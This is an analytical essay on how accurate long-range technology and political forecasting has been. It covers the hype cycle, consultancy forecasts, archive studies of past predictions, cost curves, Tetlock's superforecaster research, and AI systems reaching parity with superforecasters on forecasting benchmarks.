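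Gartner is best known for the hype cycle, a curve it has published since 1995. The curve shows expectations of a new technology rising to a peak, falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and recovering slowly as users learn what the technology is good for. Each year Gartner places a few dozen emerging technologies on the curve and estimates how many years each will take to become mainstream. Readers can compare these forecasts with later editions.

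In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the 2000 to 2016 editions of Gartner's Hype Cycle, a yearly chart that places emerging technologies on a curve of expectations. More than 200 technologies had appeared, just over 50 of them for only a single year. Mullany estimated that about 20% of those Gartner followed for several years became obsolete before they reached any mainstream success. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as expected. Some of the period's most important technologies did not appear early on, including the virtualisation software that lets one server do the work of many.

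Mullany sorted the technologies informally, and a technology can leave the list without having failed, because Gartner drops entries to make room for new ones and runs separate curves for particular industries. The 50 entries that appeared for only one year are therefore weaker evidence against Gartner's forecasts than they look. The technologies that Gartner never listed are stronger evidence, since a company that relied on the chart would not have learned about them from it.

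*The Economist* reached a similar result in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despair to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. Many others become widely used without any crash. A fall in enthusiasm is therefore a poor predictor of recovery, though the curve's upward slope on the right encourages readers to expect one.

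### Incentives and the defence of "potential"

Cisco and Ericsson sell the equipment that connected devices need. According to Hunn, in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion connected devices included about 20 billion on mobile networks, its own line of business, and the later cut removed nearly all of them. Consultancies sell advice on coming changes, and clients who expect little change have less reason to buy it.

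Large numbers also bring publicity. Within weeks, the World Economic Forum's *We could be spending an hour a day in the metaverse* (2022) repeated Gartner's prediction and called it "a new study". In IEEE Spectrum's view, the 50 billion figure did more than any other statistic to raise expectations of the internet of things. Journalists had lower forecasts to choose from, such as ABI's 30 billion.

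Consulting firms lose little when a forecast is wrong, but their clients may lose a lot. McKinsey Global Institute itself pointed out that in the late 1990s, belief in online exchanges where businesses would trade with each other led to the creation of more than 1,500 of them, and that most have vanished along with billions of dollars of investment.

The firms usually reply that they publish only scenarios or estimates of potential value. Vestberg presented Ericsson's figure of 50 billion connected devices as a vision, and the company disputed the criticism when the IoT M2M Council contacted it in 2020. This defense has some merit, because a company deciding whether to study a technology can use an estimate of how large the market might become. If the analyst lists the assumptions, the client can replace the ones that look wrong. McKinsey's 2013 report did much of this.

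But a client also needs to know how likely the potential is to be realized, and the firms seldom say. A range doesn't tell them this if the outcome can fall below its lower end, as it did for self-driving vehicles. A firm also can't fairly rely on a caveat that it leaves out of its own publicity. Cisco wrote that it "believed" there would be 50 billion devices, and Gartner wrote that people "will" spend an hour a day in the metaverse. Readers could reasonably take both as forecasts.

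The famous cases probably make the industry look worse than it is, because people repeat ridiculous misses more often than better forecasts, such as McKinsey's estimate for wind and solar power. No one has scored a full list of any large firm's forecasts, so there is no hit rate to compare with those of Kurzweil or the science fiction writers. Neither incentives nor lack of expertise can explain every error. AT&T gained nothing from underestimating the mobile phone a hundredfold, and the people who made that forecast knew the telephone business as well as anyone.

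## How well do experts forecast technology decades ahead?

Researchers have gone back to old forecasts by engineers, military analysts and government agencies and checked as many as they could. Their results are better evidence about specialists in general than one terrible forecast of mobile phone sales. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular technology did not improve it at all. People predicted the effects of a technology less accurately than the technology itself.

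### One hundred innovations by 2000

The best-known list of this kind appeared in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a strategist famous for his work on nuclear war. It named 100 technical innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the 20th century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight people with backgrounds in industry and universities rated each one. They used a five-point scale, described in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016): 1 for "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true), 2 for "Okay" (a good one that came true), 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops" and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

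Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The rule is fairly strict. If six judges answered "Okay" and two answered "Not Yet", the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

The judges gave the highest marks to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses of lasers. They gave the lowest marks to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and an inexpensive missile defence. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

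Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, and no other field did better than 50%. He suggests that these technologies had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. There was no such trend for hibernation. This explanation is plausible, but some of the computing forecasts were also easy. Large companies were already buying computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" was a modest step.

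Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considers whether they meant something weaker, but finds evidence against this in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They described those as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the hundred innovations on their main list higher chances.

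Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave each of the hundred innovations on their list a 90% chance, and 45 came true. Their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Even at 65%, they would have scored 0.29. A list of innovations that are "very likely" by 2000 is a set of predictions, although Kahn and Wiener wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, and most of it consists of scenarios that they did not call likely.

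Other graders reached similar results. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston who calls himself a soft grader, tried to be tough and found that 49% of Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions had clearly occurred by 2000, with another 25% close. Graders disagreed much more about Kurzweil's predictions, perhaps because Kahn and Wiener wrote short statements about single inventions, which leave graders less to dispute.

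### Why one archive gives 76% and another 37%

Karnofsky took two of his hit rates from summaries of other archive studies. The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). The 37% matches the hit rate for technology forecasts in Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology.

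Kott and Perconti collected predictions of what armies would have by 2020. Their five sources, dating from 1991 to 2000, were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the papers of a US Army planning project and a novel. They left out anything too vague to judge and reduced the rest to 81 statements, such as that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists then rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four ratings for each. Where the ratings differed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing view, giving more weight to the raters who knew the subject best. The average rating across all 81 statements was 0.76.

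Kott and Perconti used generous scoring rules. They counted a statement as entirely true if, by the end of 2020, any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even as an experiment. They did not require any army to have adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as on technology. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Luu refused to score statements with such caveats.

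Some of the statements were also easy. A 1996 report, for example, forecast a stealthy cruise missile, but the US Air Force had put one into service several years earlier. Other statements contradicted each other. One forecaster expected no laser weapons on ground or air vehicles, while two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could destroy other aircraft. The 76% is therefore the score for a mixed collection of statements, not for any one forecaster.

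Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so they had an interest in showing that the Army can plan research decades ahead. They had the forecasts rated about two years before the 2020 deadline. They also acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted, which can matter more to an army than a false alarm. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeated the figure for NATO as "76% or better".

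The consultancy Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All were for at least ten years ahead, and they covered population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Mullins could check 435 of them. It counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened close to the predicted date. The margin was 30% of the forecast's length on either side, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 succeeded.

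The two rules give opposite results for the stealthy cruise missile. The forecast looked 24 years ahead, from 1996 to 2020, so under Mullins's rule the missile had to appear between 2013 and 2027. Because it appeared around 1990, Mullins would have marked the forecast wrong, but under Kott and Perconti's rule the forecast is entirely true.

| Grader | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
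|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Hines | The same 100 | Clearly occurred by 2000 | 49% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts of ten years or more | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the date | 37% |

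The choice of documents affects measured accuracy as much as the scoring rule does. Mullins's team had applied the same 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts for *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Kott and Perconti report that in that study 38% to 39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. In the 2018 study, 36% of forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded, about the same as the 34% of ten-year forecasts. Open Philanthropy had picked the 2018 documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the improvement.

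The 30% rule also favours long forecasts, since it gives a thirty-year forecast a window of 18 years and a ten-year forecast a window of six. A larger study by the same team for the US defence department in 2012 checked 1,055 forecasts and again found the short ones more accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Accuracy probably falls as forecasts extend to ten years ahead, but the evidence on longer forecasts is contradictory.

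### Do some methods work better than others?

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer models 38%, those from scenarios 30% and those from polls of experts 16%. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that every method beats guessing. The data don't support this for the expert polls. The statistical test could detect only methods that were worse than guessing, so failing to prove that the polls were worse doesn't show that they were better.

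The ranking also depends on very few documents. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report on space. Without it, the trend forecasts succeeded about 37% of the time, no better than the computer models. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the research organisation RAND.

Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts in their sample were the most likely to come true eventually, while numerical methods were better at predicting the date. In Mullins's 2018 statistical sample, however, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 trend forecasts.

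### Polling experts in rounds

The RAND study used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed in the 1950s. Researchers question experts separately over several rounds, each time showing them the others' anonymous answers and asking whether they want to change their own. This is meant to share information without letting a senior or talkative person sway the rest. Mullins cites research by the forecasting specialist J. Scott Armstrong in which experts who worked out a forecast together did markedly worse than the average of their separate forecasts.

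The RAND panel scored low partly because of how it worded its forecasts. One forecast was that by 1984 armies would use a lightweight rocket-type weapon that one person could carry, which describes the bazooka of 1942. The researchers who checked this forecast assumed they had misunderstood it. The expert forecasts that came true did so on average six years earlier than predicted, which could reflect either caution or the inclusion of inventions that already existed.

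A later Delphi study did better. In 1981 its experts predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right thirty years later. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably wasn't just guessing. But coin-tossing is a weak standard, because anyone familiar with hospitals might have seen that some of the nine rejected developments were far-fetched.

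Some specialists doubt that accuracy is the right test. The US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes accuracy as desirable but not necessary for a successful forecast, and other researchers value the consensus that a panel reaches. A ministry may benefit from agreement among its experts on priorities. But if it also publishes expected arrival dates for each technology, their accuracy still matters because readers will plan around them.

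### Expert estimates against cost curves

Most of these forecasts concern whether a technology will exist. Its price can also be forecast with a formula instead of expert judgement. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Under Wright's law, the general version of this finding, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total made so far.

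Suppose a new battery costs $100 when factories have made a million of them, and its cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. At two million batteries it costs $80, at four million $64 and at eight million about $51. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so at a billion batteries the cost is 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $11.

This calculation gives a quantity, and the date depends on how fast production grows. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year, it reaches a billion in about 20 years. At 20% a year, it takes about 38. As long as production grows at a steady rate, cost also falls by a steady percentage each year, about 10% in the faster case. Researchers who project that yearly fall forward without using production figures call their method Moore's law, by analogy with computer chips.

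In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on the costs of 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted both laws to the data up to that year and compared the resulting forecasts with later costs. Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's law.

A 2021 study in *PNAS* by Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared these methods with expert forecasts. The researchers gathered estimates from earlier surveys in which energy experts had predicted a technology's cost in a future year and given a range to show their uncertainty. They then used the methods to make forecasts from cost data up to various past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. This comparison was possible for six energy technologies, including solar panels and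 wind power.

The cost curves' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were. The experts were also overconfident, and the actual costs fell inside their ranges much less often than inside the cost curves' ranges. Neither approach did well, though, as both underestimated how far costs would fall for almost every technology.

Forecasts of solar power had the largest errors, and they stayed wrong for years. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. *The Economist* pointed out in 2024 that solar capacity had passed that level in 2016. The world now installs more than 244 gigawatts every year.

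Extrapolating from past growth would have been far more accurate. Solar capacity had grown by just under 40% a year in the previous decade. Continued growth at that rate after 2009 would have produced about 220 gigawatts by the end of 2016 and about 2,900 by the end of 2024. The actual figures were about 300 and about 2,200. The agency correctly says that its figures are scenarios showing what would follow from governments' existing policies, but governments used them as forecasts, and the agency kept publishing projections that were too low long after the pattern was clear.

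Projections of solar costs were just as cautious. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections for the 2010s from the large models that climate researchers use. On average, the models projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of more than 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would cut costs by about a quarter, while the actual rate would cut them by about four-fifths.

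Cost curves also have limits. Nuclear power stations in the United States became more expensive as companies built more of them. Anyone using Wright's law has to guess future production, so a test that uses actual production makes the law look more accurate than it would have been at the time. The technologies with long cost records are mostly ones that succeeded. Growth can also slow, as it did for wind power, which is one reason McKinsey's estimate for wind and solar was more accurate than an extrapolated trend.

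### What survives Muehlhauser's objections

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more when choosing grants, so Muehlhauser searched for studies like Albright's. He concluded in his 2019 review that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, including the one he had commissioned from Mullins.

He had other reasons besides vague wording. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, so there is no baseline, and he is not convinced by Mullins's estimate for random guessing. Few of the organisations planned to check their forecasts, which gave the forecasters little reason to be careful. Forecasters were not randomly assigned to methods, so an apparent difference between methods may come from the subjects each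 method was used on.

He thinks Tetlock's studies come closest to avoiding these problems, but when he wrote, Tetlock had published results for hardly any forecasts of ten years or more. (The 25-year results came out later.)

Some readers thought that Open Philanthropy's review asked too broad a question. One commenter on a copy posted to the forum LessWrong was puzzled that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible, as if there were one yes-or-no answer. How far ahead anyone can forecast surely depends on the subject.

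The archive studies support the view that information technology is easier to predict than other fields. Muehlhauser's objections are strongest against a single hit rate such as 76%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. They are weaker against a comparison within one study, where the same graders apply the same rules to every forecast. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time under either of the two definitions of a correct forecast they tested. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, though they could not say why. With Albright's result, the pattern appears in three sets of forecasts checked by different people.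 Easier questions could explain part of the gap, but it is large in all three.

Kahn and Wiener would still have been overconfident if every prediction Hines judged a near miss had counted as a success. Their success rate would then have been 74%, well below 90%.

The cost comparisons avoid most of the problems Muehlhauser raised. Each forecast gives a number and a date, so it can be checked against the recorded price and compared with a mechanical forecast. The mechanical forecasts were more accurate than the experts', and this is the firmest result in this literature. It applies only to technologies already being manufactured, because a cost curve needs a production record. Forecasters considering something like hibernation in 1967 had only judgement to go on.

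## Do superforecasters beat specialists?

Cost curves predicted prices better than energy experts did, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had already found something similar in politics. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces his work to the 1980s, when respected analysts disagreed so deeply about the cold war that he wondered what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists, checked them against the outcomes and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He then led the project that produced the first superforecasters, and later helped to test them against specialists on the same questions.

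### Foxes and hedgehogs

About 280 people took part in Tetlock's study, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They made about 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound. The often-cited figure of 82,361 seems to count every probability they gave, about three per prediction. In the usual question, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political Judgment*, the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

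A forecaster who knew nothing could give the three outcomes equal probabilities, and Tetlock likened such a forecaster to a chimpanzee throwing darts. An expert with some knowledge can still score worse than the chimpanzee. Suppose she always puts 70% on her favourite outcome, 20% on her second choice and 10% on her third, and these come true 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Her favourite is right more often than a random pick, which would be right a third of the time. But because she is overconfident, she averages 0.69 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, while equal probabilities always score 0.67.

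The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple baseline. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Knowledge helped up to a point, which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put at roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Beyond that, a doctorate or a professorship added almost nothing to accuracy.

Collins partly defends the experts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The questions listed only sensible answers, so the experts got no credit for knowing that other answers were absurd, and Berkeley undergraduates who took the same test did very badly. The experts also had nothing at stake in the survey, and probably answered much of it off the top of their heads. Collins accepts that this does not explain why they did so badly in their own fields, where some of them must have had models they could use.

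The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their political ideology, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock took his names for the two styles from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything and often call an outcome certain or impossible. "Foxes" draw on many small ideas, change their minds and often say "however". Hedgehogs did worse than chance. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, against less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Even the best foxes only came close to the better extrapolation formulas.

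Knowing more made the hedgehogs' forecasts worse. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock explains that they use their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions. That may be why Kaku's many interviews with scientists did not improve his forecasts.

Tetlock also found that the experts with the highest media profiles forecast worse than the others. According to PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019), hedgehogs dominate the media and are most often wrong. An editor who wants a clear story has good reason to prefer a guest who is sure of the answer. The finding doesn't show whether experts become famous because they are confident or grow more confident after becoming famous.

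### The tournament and the 30% claim

US intelligence agencies wanted better forecasts after wrongly concluding, before the 2003 war, that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. From 2011 to 2015 their research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions concerned events a month to a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

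The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and put the most accurate 2%, the superforecasters, into teams of their own. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of them remained superforecasters from one year to the next, far more than if their scores had been due to luck alone.

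The superforecasters owe much of their fame to a claim, reported by the columnist David Ignatius in the *Washington Post* in 2013, that they beat intelligence analysts by about 30%, although the analysts could read secret information. The closest published evidence is a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices on a market where intelligence analysts traded on the same questions. The project's best method of combining forecasts beat the analysts' market by roughly a third.

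Leech and others at Arb Research examined this evidence in 2022 and found that it does not support the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts. The Good Judgment Project's winning forecast combined the opinions of all its volunteers, not only its superforecasters, and used a different method from the analysts' to combine them. When the project ran its own prediction market for its volunteers, they did about as well as the analysts.

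The method of combining forecasts matters because people often hold different pieces of the evidence. If ten people with separate reasons each put an event at 70%, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more than 70% sure. The project's formula therefore pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, while the analysts' market price was not adjusted this way. One such formula squares the odds, turning 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.02.

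It is still impressive that volunteers matched professionals who had access to secrets. But the analysts traded on questions from all over the world, so few of them can have been specialists in the subject of any one question. The tournament showed that some people are consistently good at forecasting short-range political questions, but it did not settle whether they would beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects.

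### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock had earlier tested specialists over a much longer period. In 1988 and 1997 he asked professionals how likely it was that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The study used slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Its generalists were also professionals and, unlike the superforecasters Tetlock later picked, were not selected for past accuracy.

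*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* scores forecasters on pairs of countries in which one got the bomb and the other did not. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave the higher probability to the country that got it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the 25-year proliferation questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, which means specialists would misorder 3 pairs in 100 and generalists 11. The specialists' lead was larger at 25 years than at shorter horizons.

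Specialists had no advantage on border questions, which everyone found harder. Even the five-year forecasts, the easiest, scored only 0.86. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that expertise helped with proliferation because the subject is technical. Specialists raised fewer false alarms about proliferation, probably because they knew which countries lacked the reactors, the materials or the wish to build a bomb. But a secession can depend on crowds, where each person decides partly by guessing what the others will do, and specialists can't work that out in advance either.

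The proliferation result is based on very few events. Pakistan and North Korea are the only clear cases of countries joining the nuclear powers after 1988, and Pakistan's programme was already well known. A ranking score also does not measure whether the probabilities were too high or too low overall. Still, the specialists' advantage over 25 years goes against the common belief that expertise adds nothing to political forecasts.

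### The tournament of 2022

The best direct comparison of superforecasters with specialists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. The tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

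The participants answered 172 questions with deadlines as late as 2100, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on those 38. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

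The two groups tied despite large errors in opposite directions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes) and specialists 60 times (0.60 million).

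Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The table shows the average probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
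| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters and experts had similar, very poor Brier scores on this question, at 0.95 and 0.84. The difference is clearer as betting odds, because superforecasters would have offered about 42 to 1 against a gold medal and experts about 11 to 1. A winning bet on AI would have earned about four times as much at the superforecasters' odds.

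Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but none that it beat the trend baseline.

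The institute attributes the baselines' success partly to the questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always expects no change scores very well on questions about catastrophes until one occurs, but gives no warning of it. The baselines' high scores therefore don't make them good guides to the risks the tournament was about.

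One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether short-range accuracy shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. The two groups disagreed a great deal about the long run. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. Short-run accuracy gave no reason to favour either view, because its correlation with forecasters' estimates was close to zero for every long-term risk the institute examined.

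With only 38 questions, a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Why the skill may not carry over

The superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did in hydrogen, carbon capture and AI. Their forecasts were more accurate than the specialists' on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. A general tendency to expect little change would explain both results, even if the two groups were equally knowledgeable.

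That tendency helps in the contests where superforecasters earn their title. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 70% of questions resolve "No". Governments usually survive the year and most feared wars don't start, so forecasters who start from the base rate and move cautiously usually score well. IARPA's organisers also chose questions whose answers looked uncertain, so forecasters got little practice with events that seemed to have a 2% chance but happened anyway. Tetlock told the World Economic Forum in 2017 that "predicting change is the great challenge".

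This kind of caution fails when progress compounds. Suppose an AI system solves 2% of a set of hard problems in January and 4% in July. A forecaster who expects two more percentage points every six months will predict 10% two years after the first test, while one who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32%. The data from the first six months fit both forecasts. AI specialists were more likely to expect doubling because they had seen scores on earlier tests rise from very low to high within a few years.

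The four AI questions provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because rapid progress in language models decided them all. The tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the models then improved faster than almost anyone expected. The experts' better forecasts may also reflect enthusiasm more than insight, since people tend to enter a field whose technology they expect to succeed. The climate specialists were just as hopeful, and their forecasts were wrong.

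But the superforecasters' error has lasted through several years of feedback, which makes it harder to attribute to one surprise. Todd (2026) reviews forecasts for 2025 and 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and again finds that superforecasters underestimated the outcome by more than AI experts did.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. They appeared to beat the site's crowd but did much worse than superforecasters. On ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best model in 2025 trailed superforecasters by 0.02 Brier points. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that models were improving by about 0.016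 points a year, and its later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026.

AI models appear to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading one, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, which makes a real human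 lead over them more plausible.

Harford reports that by October the superforecasters had scored 68.9 on the contest's index, the best AI systems 68.8 and the public 62.8. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50. Someone who assigned a 68.9% probability to every event that then happened would score 68.9, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. The public's equivalent Brier score is about 0.138.

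Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. The human score dates from mid-2024, and the company's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters then worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They usually discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts, and the project's randomised trials found that teams beat individuals. These objections are sound, and the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time. It promised to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

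Chance is unlikely to explain why AI systems from three separate developers were close to the human mark by July. The organisers test many systems every two weeks, and one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that one of them would eventually pass the mark by chance. This would be a serious problem if only one system had come level.

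Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems mostly copy betting markets. The contest gives them the market price for about half its questions, and one earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. The criticism is reasonable, but the superforecasters did not clearly beat the market price either. *The copier line* reports that, of all entrants, the superforecasters' median forecast and Cassi's system came closest to beating it.

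Good Judgment's best example of human judgement concerns US interest rates. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's decisions and found it about as accurate as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score by less than 0.01, and would have worsened it by 24 times as much if there had been no cut. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but the evidence would be stronger if someone without a stake in the result had compared the forecasts.

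Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 round, in which ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions. Metaculus picks these forecasters for their records on the site. They had three days for each question and could discuss it together. AI bots answered the same questions without seeing the professionals' forecasts, and Metaculus chose the ten-bot team by its results on other questions.

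A question that resolves "Yes" is scored as 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, equivalent to saying 57% when the professionals said 70%. By spring 2026 the average had risen to −1.25, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, equivalent to 69.8% against 70%. The professionals no longer have the "large margin" in this contest that Good Judgment had cited as evidence for human superiority.

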